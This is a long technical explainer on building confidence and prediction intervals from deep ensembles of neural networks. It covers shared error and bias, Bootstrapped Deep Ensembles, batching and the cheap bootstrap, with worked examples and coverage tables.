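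Weather forecasters have long tested ensembles using the stronger assumption that the true weather is exchangeable with the M members of a forecast. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, explains that under this assumption the typical error of the ensemble mean should be about √((M + 1)/M) times the spread. This is the same factor as the √(1 + 1/M) in the t-interval. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) also needs it because the mean of a finite ensemble is itself uncertain. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) applies the test to deep ensembles that predict river flow. If the error is still larger than the spread after correcting for the number of members, it has components that disagreement between members does not represent, including any error they share.

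Real ensembles can be far from R = 1. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, examined two published methods for predicting the energy needed to form a molecule, each with an ensemble of eight neural networks. For each of 472 predictions, he divided the error by the spread. If the spread were the right size, the variance of this ratio would be about 1.4 (above 1 because s comes from only eight values). It was 59 for one method and 4.3 for the other. If R were the same for all molecules, these variances would correspond to R values of about 42 and 3. The first method's figures depend heavily on molecules where the networks agreed very closely and were wrong. Allowing for a plausible uncertainty in the laboratory measurements only reduced 59 to 29 and 4.3 to 4.1, so much of the variance not reflected in the spread must have come from errors that the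 eight networks shared.

### What a shared error does to the interval for the average

The interval mean ± t·s/√M is a confidence interval for μ, which differs from f(x) by the shared error. It is therefore unsuitable as a confidence interval for f(x), even though such an interval doesn't have to account for noise.

The running example shows how this can go wrong. Here f(x) is 9.5, the shared error is 0.7 and μ is 10.2. The interval from 9.00 to 12.40 contains both f(x) and μ, but only because the stray member makes it so wide. The other four members have a mean of 10.1 and a spread of 0.32, which with t = 3.18 gives an interval from 9.60 to 10.60. This interval contains μ, as it should, but not f(x).

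Again, adding members doesn't help. If the shared error has the same variance as each member's own error, the nominal 95% interval for the average contains f(x) 68% of the time with five members, 49% with ten and 35% with 20. To correct for this, Sluijterman and colleagues add a separate estimate of the shared-error variance to s²/M under the square root. They prove that the multiplier with M − 1 degrees of freedom is then large enough, provided that the errors are normal with mean zero. The estimate covers only the part of the shared error that comes from chance variation in the training outcomes. If all members err in the same direction at some input for another reason, such as a network too simple for the task, Sluijterman and colleagues found in simulations that coverage there can still be very low.

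### Members that are not independent

The derivation requires the members' own errors to be independent only given the training data. All members learned from the same examples, so a different training set would shift their outputs together, but that shift is part of the shared error. Separate random starting weights and separate shuffling of the data are enough to make the remaining errors independent.

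Some ways of saving computing time make the members dependent on one another. A team might start all five from one large pretrained network and retrain each copy briefly, or save five versions of a single network at different points of one training run. The members' outputs then have a shared part, which the spread s does not measure. If the shared part accounts for half of the variance across fully separate training runs, s reflects only the other half. The nominal 95% interval still has the right coverage for a sixth retrained copy of the same pretrained network, but it contains the output of a network trained entirely afresh only 84% of the time. With five snapshots of one run, even the coverage for a sixth snapshot is doubtful, because neighbouring snapshots resemble each other more than distant ones and so are not exchangeable.

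Selecting members can also make the interval too narrow, though less obviously. If a team trains 20 networks and keeps the five that agree best, the spread of those five is too small because they were chosen for their agreement. Replacing a member that failed on held-out data is a mild and usually sensible form of selection. The interval then applies to the output of one more member that would also have passed the check.

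### Outputs that are not normal

The argument for normal errors comes from classical statistics. If a model has a fixed number of adjustable parameters and a single best fit, its estimates become normally distributed as the training set grows, under certain conditions. Sluijterman and colleagues give this argument but note that it does not prove that errors are normal for neural networks, which lack such guarantees.

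They also checked whether errors were normal in a simulation based on Boston house prices. They trained networks on 100 artificial datasets, for which they knew the true f(x), and plotted the errors of one member at 28 test inputs. The errors looked normal at most inputs, though at many inputs their centre was not zero. This is encouraging, but the t-interval relies on a slightly different assumption, that networks trained on the *same* data differ from each other by normally distributed amounts. Each of the 100 networks had its own training outcomes, so the plots combine the error that ensemble members share with each member's own error. That sum can look normal even when one of the two errors does not.

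The five outputs of the running example fit a normal distribution poorly. The first four have a mean of 10.1 and a spread of 0.32, and the fifth lies 3.0 above that mean. If the outputs were normally distributed, a fifth would be this far away only about 0.3% of the time, or just under 2% after allowing for the fact that any of the five could have been the odd one. It is more plausible that training sometimes produces a quite different model, which would give the members' distribution two humps or a long tail.

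Suppose that 90% of training runs give an output close to 10 and the other 10% give one close to 13. In 59% of five-member ensembles, all five outputs are close to 10, so the 95% interval is narrow and misses any new member near 13. Its coverage for one more member is about 86%. Nearly all of the other ensembles contain both groups, so s is large and the interval contains nearly all members' outputs. Average coverage is about 91%, but in most ensembles the user sees no sign of the second group. A very large ensemble doesn't fix the interval either. With a mean of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the interval runs from 8.5 to 12.1 and contains only 90% of members. With that many members, a plot of the outputs would be more useful.

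The interval for the average depends less on normality, because averages tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual values are not normal. Pernot tested the t-statistic of an average on errors with other distributions. With five values, its variance is 2 if the errors are normal, and he found variances between 1.7 and 2.4 for a wide range of other shapes. From ten values on, he considers the effect mostly negligible. The interval for one more member doesn't benefit from averaging, because it has to contain a single draw from whatever distribution the members follow.

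Pernot himself calls it illusory to expect reliable prediction intervals from ensembles of fewer than several hundred values. He recommends reporting only a standard uncertainty, because turning a standard deviation into an interval always requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. That advice seems too strict for a rough interval that the user will later check and adjust on fresh data. But he is right that the 95% coverage of a t-interval depends on an assumed shape, which five outputs cannot confirm.

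### With the median in the centre

The derivation uses the mean, so it needs adjusting if the median is used instead. The median of five normal draws has a variance of about 0.287σ², compared with 0.2σ² for the mean. Adding the new member's own variance of σ² changes the factor from √1.2 to about √1.29, which increases the half-width in the running example from 4.16 to 4.31. The interval for one more member, centred on the median of 10.2, is 5.9 to 14.5.

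With the median in place of the mean, the t-distribution is only approximate. The statistic (m_new − median)/s equals (m_new − mean)/s minus (median − mean)/s. The first term follows a t-distribution scaled by √1.2, but the second has a different distribution with much lighter tails.

The error is small enough to ignore. For five normal outputs, the interval around the median with the factor √1.29 contains one more member's output about 95.3% of the time. Without the adjustment, the factor is √1.2 and the figure is about 94.8%. The choice of centre matters much less than noise and shared error, which can reduce coverage from 95% to 63%.

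Both figures depend on the ordinary standard deviation s, and the multiplier of 2.776 compensates for the variability of s. If the smaller and less stable robust spread replaces s, the same multiplier gives too little coverage. The figures also assume normal outputs, but users usually choose the median because of stray members. With stray members, neither the mean-centred nor the median-centred interval has exact coverage.

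### The range from the lowest to the highest member

There is a way to drop the normal distribution altogether. Suppose only that the M members and the next one are exchangeable, and that ties don't occur. The next output is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking from lowest to highest. It comes out lowest with probability 1/(M + 1) and highest with the same probability, and in all other cases it lies between two existing outputs. So the range from the lowest to the highest member contains one more member with probability

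(M − 1)/(M + 1).

The argument doesn't involve s, μ or any formula for the shape of the distribution, so it would also hold for the two-group ensemble. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) uses the same fact about ranks to build intervals for new outcomes.

Datta and colleagues trace the idea to 1939, when the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys considered the case of two observations. He assigned a probability of one third each to the next observation falling below both, between them and above both. The statistician Bruce Hill later extended the rule to any number of observations. Fisher objected to Jeffreys's version because he took such probabilities to be frequencies under repetition, not degrees of belief about a particular case. The frequency interpretation is enough for an ensemble, because if a user repeatedly trains M + 1 networks, the last one will fall inside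 the range of the others at the stated rate.

With five members, that rate is 4/6, or 67%. In the running example, the range is 9.8 to 13.1, and about one new member in three should fall outside it. Ten members give 82% and 20 give 90%. Reaching 95% takes 39 members, since 38/40 = 0.95. Few teams will train 39 copies of a large network for this purpose, but training 39 small networks on tabular data may take only minutes. With 79 members, the user can drop the lowest and highest outputs and still have a 95% interval, which protects the interval against an occasional extreme run.

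If the outputs are normal, the range of 39 members is on average about 6% wider than the t-interval from the same 39. The t-interval's advantage is at small M, since it reaches a nominal 95% with only five networks. In the example, it extends from 6.54 to 14.86, far beyond any member's output. The rank argument accounts for 67 percentage points of that coverage, and the other 28 come from assuming a normal distribution.

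The range of the members contains the outcome y with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1) if y is exchangeable with the members. Noise or a shared error breaks that condition, as it does for the t-interval. The range does not assume normality, but with 39 members and an R of 9 it would still miss about half of the outcomes.

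## What members trained on the same data cannot show

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and data order, so anything that shifts all their predictions equally does not change their spread or the width of the t-interval.

Five straight lines fitted to the same data in the Penn State skin-cancer lesson would be identical, so a t-interval computed from their spread would have zero width. But the 95% confidence interval at 40 degrees north extends 5.5 deaths to either side of the line, because the line would vary from sample to sample.

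### Data error and bias

Neural network members do have a spread, but it also misses the error they share. If we drew many training sets of equal size from the same source and trained an infinitely large ensemble on each, the ensembles' average outputs at input x would scatter around a central value. The difference between one ensemble's average and that value is the data error, and the difference between the central value and f(x) is the bias. The shared error b(x) is the sum of the two. Averaging over many training sets removes the data error but leaves the bias.

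The variance of a single network's output over all these repetitions also has two parts, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate with the law of total variance:

total variance = average over training sets of the variance between seeds + variance over training sets of the average over seeds.

A deep ensemble estimates the variance between seeds for the one training set it has. It gives no information about the variance over training sets, and neither variance includes bias. Jiménez and colleagues trace bias to two causes. The network design may be unable to represent f, or training may stop short of the best function the design allows, because data are finite and regularization (penalties that keep the weights small) favours smoother functions. Jiménez and colleagues consider the second cause more important in deep learning, because large networks can approximate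 almost any function.

A simulation by Jiménez and colleagues shows both gaps. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the function goes through more than seven full waves with almost no noise. Above 0.4 it declines smoothly, but the noise is large. To measure the total variance, they trained 10 networks on each of 20 separate training sets. A deep ensemble of 10 members trained on one set captured only the variance between seeds and so underestimated the total. Below 0.4, the regularized networks all smoothed over the waves in much the same way, so their spread was small where their error was large. Their variance outputs were high there despite the low noise, because these outputs are fitted to the typical squared distance between outcome and prediction, whatever its cause. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of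 this kind as a lower bound on model uncertainty.

Let σ²_classical be the variance of the data error and σ²_optim the variance of a member's own error (σ² in the previous section), the names that Sluijterman and colleagues use. The average of M members then has the variance

σ²_classical + σ²_optim/M.

Only the own-error part shrinks as M grows, so the t-interval for the average is too narrow in a large ensemble. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) does not divide the variance between members by M, on the grounds that doing so would automatically narrow the interval with each extra initialization. The paper also states that the result is a constructed measure, not the sampling variance of the ensemble mean. The undivided variance keeps the interval from shrinking toward zero width as M grows, but the width depends on how much training runs differ, which may be unrelated to σ²_classical.

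### What the spread measures in very wide networks

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, work out exactly what the spread measures in a simplified kind of network. Its hidden layer stays at its random starting weights, and training sets only the output weights. The output is

h(x) = (1/√D) · Σ θ_j φ(ω_j, x),

a sum over D features φ, where the ω_j are random and fixed and the θ_j are trained. With more features than training examples (D > N), many choices of θ reproduce the training outcomes exactly, and training from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares. Members share the training data and differ in their random ω_j.

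The features at a new input x consist of a part that a linear formula can predict from the features at the training inputs, and a remainder. Substituting this into the fitted model gives

m_i(x) = h_∞(x) + remainder_i(x),

where h_∞ is the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The term h_∞ does not depend on the random ω_j, so it is identical for all members. Dern and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the features, that the remainder averages exactly zero over random draws.

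An infinite ensemble of such models therefore gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. In an illustration with six training points, the average of 10,000 finite models looked the same as the infinitely wide one. It also follows that the variance between members is the expected squared distance between a finite model and the infinitely wide one, so the spread estimates how far the prediction would move if the network were much larger. In the notation used so far, the infinitely wide model h_∞ is f + b and the remainder is e_i, so the spread carries no information about how wrong the infinitely wide model is.

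At a training input, every member reproduces the recorded outcome, so the spread is zero. If f(x) is 9.5 and noise pushed that outcome to 10.4, every member outputs 10.4 and is wrong by 0.9.

There is a special case in which the spread does have a standard meaning. If the features behave like independent normal draws, the variance between members is

r²(x) · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1).

Here ‖h_∞‖² measures the size and roughness of the fitted function, and r²(x) is the variance that a Gaussian process would assign at x. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function as a random draw and computes the uncertainty that remains given the data. In this case the spread ranks inputs by uncertainty in the same order as the Gaussian process, but its absolute size depends on D, the number of features. With six examples, going from 200 to 400 features raises the denominator from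 193 to 393, which halves the variance without any new data.

With more realistic features, even the ranking can fail. Dern and colleagues compared the spread with the Gaussian-process variance for ReLU features, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, and found substantial differences across the input range. They conclude that the spread in this case does not match any conventional notion of uncertainty.

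It is less certain how far this applies to trained deep networks, because their hidden layers learn too. On a California housing dataset with 12,000 examples, ensembles of neural networks performed about the same as single networks with the same total number of weights. That supports the equivalence between ensembles and larger networks but does not test what the spread measures. The theorem is exact only without regularization. With a small penalty, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

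The spread can still be useful when the infinitely wide model is nearly right, because a member's distance from that model is then close to the member's error. The spread substantially understates the error when the error shared by all members is as large as their individual errors or larger.

### Bayesian readings of an ensemble

The main theoretical argument for using the spread to measure uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible networks. It multiplies each network's prior probability by the probability that network gives to the data, then rescales the results to get the posterior. If the members of an ensemble were draws from a posterior, their spread would include the uncertainty caused by finite data.

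*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that a deep ensemble is a Bayesian posterior. Empirical Bayes uses the data to choose the prior, here the one under which the observed data are most probable. The paper proves that any such prior puts all its weight on networks with the best possible fit. Since these networks explain the data equally well, updating on the data leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble whose members all reach the best fit is such a prior, so averaging its members is exact Bayesian averaging.

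The proof is sound but gives little help with intervals. A prior that puts all its weight on *one* of the best-fitting networks is equally optimal by the same criterion, and its spread is zero. A user therefore cannot use the theorem to judge whether the spread of five members is the right size. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors qualify and that all of them may be too strong, because the data no longer change them.

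The conclusion is different if the prior has to be fixed in advance. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) bring ensembles and Bayesian methods into one theory by describing training as movement through the space of probability distributions. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues summarize it, an ensemble is Bayesian under this theory only if its members train jointly, with an added term that pushes them apart. An ordinary deep ensemble has no such term, so it does not meet this condition.

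In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) identifies a case where the ordinary ensemble and the true posterior match. The network has one hidden layer with exactly as many neurons as it needs to represent the true function, and the amount of data goes to infinity. The posterior and the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble then both consist of one set of weights in every possible ordering of the hidden neurons. Reordering neurons does not change what a network computes, so the outputs have zero spread. This is correct because infinite data also remove the error that the members share. The result does not guarantee that the spread is correct with a finite training set.

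Another option is to change the training. Very wide ensembles trained on squared error do not correspond to the posterior of a Gaussian process, as earlier work had found. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) therefore adds to each member a random function that training cannot alter. In the limit of infinite width, the trained members then behave like draws from a posterior, and their predictions are provably more conservative than those of a standard ensemble. In experiments with wide networks of finite width, the benefit appeared mainly on inputs unlike the training data. The method relies on an assumption about f, since the posterior is only as good as the prior that the random functions imply.

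### How much the spread misses

An ensemble could still be useful in practice if the uncertainty it misses were small. Jain and Bates (2025) make this case in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* with four classification tasks. For each task they made 10 or 25 versions of the training set by giving the examples random weights, trained the same number of networks on each version, and split the uncertainty into a part from the seeds and a part from the reweighted data. The data part was 0.11 times the seed part on small photographs (CIFAR-10), 0.30 times on the large ImageNet collection, 0.37 times on news articles and 0.66 times on skin-lesion images, which had only 900 training examples. The uncertainty computed from an ordinary deep ensemble was 84% to 98% of the seed part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order.

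These fractions describe a single network. Averaging five members cuts the seed part to a fifth and leaves the data part unchanged. If the fractions applied to variances in regression, the data would account for 35% of the variance of a five-member average in the first task and 77% in the last. As the ensemble grows, more of its variance therefore comes from the data part, which members trained on the same data cannot show. The comparison also leaves out bias, because its theory assumes that the network can represent the true function.

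Sluijterman and colleagues found a less favourable result for regression, using a large dataset on protein structure. They trained 50 networks on identical outcomes and 50 on outcomes drawn afresh for each network, and took the difference between the two variances as σ²_classical. Below about 5,000 training examples, σ²_classical was larger than σ²_optim. It also fell roughly as 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N that statistical theory predicts for simpler models, so quadrupling the training set only halved it. The variance missing from the ensemble spread can therefore be minor or dominant, depending on the task and the amount of data, and users cannot tell which from the spread.

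Member spread also depends on network width. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) splits the variance of ensembles of wide networks into several terms. Those that involve randomness in how the starting weights steer learning shrink in proportion to 1/width. The paper proves this for shallow networks, and experiments with 100 members showed the same rate in deeper ones.

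Language models show the same trend. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, report that disagreement within an ensemble shrinks as a power of model size and does not reflect the error caused by limited capacity. But that error shrinks faster than the disagreement, so ensembles of larger models capture a larger share of the model uncertainty. This is the best recent argument for ensembles, although the evidence comes from text prediction.

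With some network designs, the members' predictions hardly differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that pass information between connected points, such as the atoms of a molecule. These networks tended to learn very similar functions whatever their starting weights, so the spread between members collapsed.

### Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles

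If the spread leaves out σ²_classical, it has to be estimated separately. The direct way would be to train a whole ensemble on each of many training sets, which few people can afford. Sluijterman and colleagues' method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, needs only 30% more training than an ordinary ensemble. For each member i it goes as follows:

1. Train the member on the full training set, and save a copy when 70% of the training is done (after 56 of 80 passes through the data in their experiments).
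2. For every training input x, draw a simulated outcome from a normal distribution with mean m_i(x) and variance v_i(x), the member's own two outputs.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of the training on the simulated outcomes.

For a new input, each member now gives its original output m_i and a retrained output r_i. The two variance estimates are

σ²_classical ≈ (1/M) Σ (r_i − m_i)² and σ²_optim ≈ s².

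The formula for σ²_classical divides the sum by M because the theory assumes the average difference is zero, so no degree of freedom goes into estimating it.

Step 2 is a form of the parametric bootstrap, which treats the fitted model as the truth, generates new data from it and checks how much a refitted model changes. Repeating the whole training from new starting weights would mix their effect with that of the new outcomes. A member that restarts from the 70% mark probably ends close to where it was before, so most of the change comes from the new outcomes.

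The confidence interval for f(x) is

mean ± t·√(σ²_classical + σ²_optim/M),

with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose that in the running example the five retrained members output 10.3, 8.9, 10.8, 10.0 and 12.3. The differences from the original outputs are 0.5, −1.0, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.8. Their squares add up to 2.5, so σ²_classical is 0.5. The own-error part is 1.875/5 = 0.375. The interval is 10.7 ± 2.776·√0.875, or 8.1 to 13.3, compared with 9.0 to 12.4 from the spread alone.

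The method rests on three assumptions:

- The noise in y is normal, with a variance that may depend on x.
- A member's error is the sum of a shared and an own part, both normal with mean zero and independent of each other.
- The differences r_i − m_i are normal with mean zero and have the same variance as the shared part.

Under the second and third assumptions, the interval contains f(x) with at least the nominal probability. Sluijterman and colleagues prove this by treating the probability of a miss as a function of how the total variance divides between the two sources. The function is convex, so it is highest when all the variance comes from one source. The ratio of error to estimated standard deviation then follows a t-distribution, with M − 1 degrees of freedom if that source is the members' own errors and M if it is the data. The tails are heavier with M − 1, so the multiplier for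 M − 1 is always large enough. For five members and a nominal 95%, the actual coverage lies between 95% and about 98%.

A prediction interval must also include the noise. The error of the ensemble average follows a scaled t-distribution and the noise is normal, and their sum has no simple formula, so the method draws samples:

1. Average the members' variance outputs to get one noise variance.
2. Draw a value t_j from the t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, and compute the centre mean + t_j·√(σ²_classical + σ²_optim/M).
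3. Draw an outcome from a normal distribution with that centre and the noise variance.
4. Repeat many times. For a 95% interval, take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the drawn outcomes.

With a noise variance of 4 in the running example, the prediction interval is about 10.7 ± 4.7. Leaving out σ²_classical would give about ± 4.3, and noise alone would give ± 3.9. When noise is large, a better estimate of the shared error changes the prediction interval much less than the confidence interval.

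### How the method did in tests

Testing a confidence interval requires the true f(x), which real data do not provide. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore built simulations from eight standard benchmark datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and used it as the true function. They fitted a second forest to the squared errors of the first and used it as the true noise variance. They then drew 100 new sets of outcomes, trained five members on each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value at each test input.

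Their score is the average squared difference between actual and nominal coverage across the test inputs. The table gives its square root, a typical distance from the nominal 80% in percentage points.

| Simulation | Confidence interval, bootstrapped | Confidence interval, ordinary | Prediction interval, bootstrapped | Prediction interval, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 28 | 33 | 15 | 19 |
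| Concrete (strength) | 16 | 29 | 9 | 12 |
| Energy (buildings) | 20 | 26 | 9 | 11 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval (ship engines) | 14 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Power (power plant) | 29 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| Yacht (drag) | 33 | 37 | 17 | 21 |
| Wine (quality) | 9 | 16 | 10 | 12 |

Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles had better confidence intervals than the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight datasets and better prediction intervals on six. On Power, the ordinary ensemble was ahead by a margin too small to show after rounding. But the bootstrapped ensembles' intervals were wider. On Concrete, the confidence intervals were 36% wider and the prediction intervals 8% wider.

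An 80% interval can exceed its nominal coverage by at most 20 points, so the remaining typical distance of 28 to 33 points means that coverage fell far below 80% at some inputs. On Boston, Power and Yacht, the bootstrapped intervals must have contained f(x) only about half of the time or less at some inputs.

Another experiment checked the variance estimates on four of the datasets, with 50 members. The true total came from 50 further networks, each trained on its own newly drawn outcomes. Sluijterman and colleagues report that the two estimates add up to within about 10% of this total. That is true for Boston (a sum of 2.43 against a total of 2.44), Concrete (12.47 against 13.03) and Energy (0.95 against 0.92), but for Kin8nm the sum was 0.0033 against 0.0027, which is 22% too high.

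The sum is also a lenient test, because s² makes up at least half of it. Subtracting s² from the Kin8nm total leaves a data variance of 0.0010, but the method estimated 0.0016. This estimate is 60% too large, which widens the interval, and Kin8nm is the only dataset where the bootstrapped confidence intervals scored worse than the ordinary ones. On all four datasets, the true data variance was 0.6 to 1.0 times the members' own variance, so it would make up about three quarters or more of the variance of a five-member average.

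The 30% retraining fraction is a compromise. With no retraining, the estimated data variance would be zero, and with complete retraining it would also include the randomness of training. Sluijterman and colleagues found that anything from 20% to 40% works and needs no tuning, but their results for Boston are less clear. Between 10% and 40% retraining, the average width of the 80% confidence interval rose steadily from 2.84 to 3.7, and the typical distance from nominal coverage fell from 34 to 25 points, with no sign of levelling off. The choice of fraction therefore partly determines the interval width. The estimate also depends on the variance outputs, because v_i(x) sets the spread of the simulated outcomes. If v_i(x) is too small, σ²_classical will be too small as well.

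### A bias that all members share

Coverage is low at some inputs because the network's errors there are biased, which retraining cannot fix. Sluijterman and colleagues plotted one member's errors for the Boston simulation. At the 13th test input the errors centred on zero, as the method assumes, but at the 15th they centred well away from zero, so the network missed in the same direction in nearly every repetition. Ordinary deep ensembles have the same problem, and the bootstrapped intervals still did better at these inputs because they were wider.

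Part of this bias probably arises because the simulated true function was a random forest, which is made of flat steps, while the trained networks tend to produce smoother functions. Replacing the forest with a neural network of the same design as the members improved the intervals a lot. For 90% confidence intervals on Boston, the bootstrapped method's typical distance from nominal coverage fell from 28 points to 17. The forest run also had no regularization, but that by itself hardly changed the results. The ordinary ensemble improved from 33 points to 18, so most of the bootstrapped method's lead disappeared along with the bias. With real data, the true function may not resemble a network.

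Like any error the members share, a bias cancels out of their spread. The retraining step also misses errors that come from an inadequate network design. It generates its outcomes from a member's own fitted function, which the network can represent, so these errors cannot show up in r_i − m_i.

The loss of coverage depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error of the ensemble average. If the two are equal, a 95% interval that correctly accounts for all the variance contains f(x) 83% of the time. If the bias is twice the standard error, coverage is 48%, and at three times it is 15%. More training data reduce the standard error, so if the bias stays the same, the intervals become narrower and contain f(x) less often.

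Other violated assumptions did less harm. When Sluijterman and colleagues repeated one simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the confidence intervals hardly changed. Strongly skewed noise made them worse and also harmed the calibration of the prediction intervals, but the researchers judge this effect much smaller than that of a large bias.

Changing the network design can reduce bias. Sluijterman and colleagues used three hidden layers because networks with a single layer had shown a much larger bias. They could see the bias because they knew the true function. Users with real data need outcomes that were not used in training, so Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

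## t-intervals from networks trained on different data

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread does not reflect the data error. If they train on different data, each member makes a different data error, and their spread reflects it. In practice there is only one data set, so methods create the different training sets by resampling it or splitting it into pieces. The multiplier again comes from a t-distribution, but the standard deviation it multiplies and the degrees of freedom depend on the method.

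### Bootstrap ensembles

In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on its own resample of the training set, drawn with replacement as in bagging. The training set stands in for the source of the data, so differences between resamples are meant to approximate differences between fresh training sets.

Tom Heskes, who later co-wrote the work on Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, gave an early description of the method for neural networks in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* (1997). He took the confidence interval from the variation among networks trained on resamples and added an estimate of the noise to get a prediction interval. He included model uncertainty because it makes up a substantial part of the total uncertainty in small data sets.

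A member trained on a resample has an error from the resample, with a variance close to σ²_classical, and an error from its random start, with variance σ²_optim. The spread s therefore estimates the standard error of a single network, √(σ²_classical + σ²_optim). Dividing s by √M doesn't give the standard error of the average, because all the resamples come from the same original sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually high outcomes, most of the resamples will too, and averaging the members' predictions doesn't remove the resulting error.

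If the two variances are equal, all errors are normal and there is no bias, the nominal 95% interval mean ± t·s/√M contains f(x) only 79% of the time with five members and 46% with 20. Without the division by √M, coverage is 97% and 99%. That interval is somewhat too wide because s includes all of the error specific to a single network, while averaging removes most of that error from the mean.

Resampling also reduces accuracy, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found for bagging, because each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lam (2022) points out in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* that refitting a model on a resample still takes roughly as much computation as the original fit.

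### Batching

Batching avoids the overlap between resamples by cutting the data into separate pieces. It is an old technique from the analysis of computer simulations, which Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, applied to neural networks. For a confidence interval, it works as follows:

1. Split the n training examples at random into K batches of equal size.
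2. Train one network on each batch, with its own random start.
3. For a new input x, compute the mean of the K outputs and their standard deviation S, with K − 1 in the denominator.
4. Report mean ± t·S/√K, where t comes from the t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose four batches give the outputs 9.7, 9.8, 10.6 and 11.1. Their mean is 10.3 and S is 0.67, so with t = 3.18 the 95% interval is 10.3 ± 1.06.

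The formula is the same as for the average of an ordinary ensemble, but here dividing by √K is correct because the batches have no examples in common. The networks' data errors are therefore independent and partly cancel in the average, though any bias the networks share remains. The unknown standard deviation of a batch network's error cancels in the t-statistic, as it does for an ordinary ensemble.

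In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) prove that, for any fixed K of at least 2, this interval's coverage approaches the nominal level as the amount of data grows. The proof applies to very wide networks after a correction has removed the randomness from training.

Batching can also estimate the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble trained on all the data. For that purpose the right unit is one network per batch. If σ²_classical is the data variance with the full training set and it shrinks as 1/n, a network trained on a batch of n/K examples has the variance

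K·σ²_classical + σ²_optim.

Dividing by K gives σ²_classical + σ²_optim/K, exactly the variance of a K-member ensemble trained on all the data, so S²/K estimates the right quantity. With an ensemble of K networks in every batch, S²/K would instead estimate σ²_classical + σ²_optim/K², which is too small. For one test input in the Boston housing data, Huang and colleagues estimated a data variance of 0.0002 and a training variance of 0.0091. The variance of a five-member ensemble is then about 0.0020, but ensembles within the batches would put it at less than 0.0006. (The t-interval around the batches' own average would stay valid with ensembles, at K times the cost.)

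On simulated data with 1,000 examples, the batching estimate from five batches was between 0% and about 27% above the true variance, depending on the number of inputs. Individual estimates vary far more. With four degrees of freedom, their standard deviation is about 70% of the true variance, and the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

Going from the batches to the full data relies on the 1/n rule, but in the protein data of Sluijterman and colleagues, σ²_classical fell only as 1/√N. At that rate, five batches would capture only about 45% of it. The 2021 derivation also assumed that random training adds the same bias whatever the training set. The researchers who derived it now call that assumption too restrictive.

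### The cheap bootstrap

Lam's cheap bootstrap keeps the resamples but needs very few of them. Train one model on the original data and B further models on B resamples. Let m be the original model's output for x, and r_1 to r_B the outputs of the others. Then

S² = (1/B) Σ (r_b − m)²,

and the interval is m ± t·S, with B degrees of freedom.

Suppose m is 10.2 and four resampled models give 9.4, 9.6, 10.5 and 10.9. The squared differences from 10.2 add up to 1.58, so S is 0.63. With t = 2.78, the interval is 10.2 ± 1.74.

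The proof starts from the usual justification of the bootstrap, that r_b − m varies across resamples in the same way as m − f(x) varies across samples. With enough data, this is true whichever sample was drawn, so the differences r_b − m are independent of the original model's error m − f(x). The B differences and the error behave like independent normal draws with the same standard deviation, so (m − f(x))/S behaves like a standard normal variable divided by the square root of the average of B squared standard normal variables. That ratio follows a t-distribution with B degrees of freedom.

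An ordinary ensemble of M members has M − 1 degrees of freedom because estimating the mean uses one. The cheap bootstrap measures distances from m, which doesn't depend on the resamples, so it keeps all B degrees of freedom. Five trainings give four degrees of freedom in either case, but the ordinary ensemble's spread contains only training randomness, while S also contains the data error. S is not divided by √B because it describes the error of the original model, not of an average.

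*Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) describes these degrees of freedom as a measure of computing effort, whereas degrees of freedom usually measure the amount of data. Even B = 1 gives a valid interval, though a very wide one. The table shows the average half-width of a 95% interval, in units of the standard error.

| Resamples B | Average half-width | Excess over unlimited resamples |
|---|---|---|
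| 1 | 10.14 | 417% |
| 2 | 3.81 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.45 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 20 | 2.06 | 5% |

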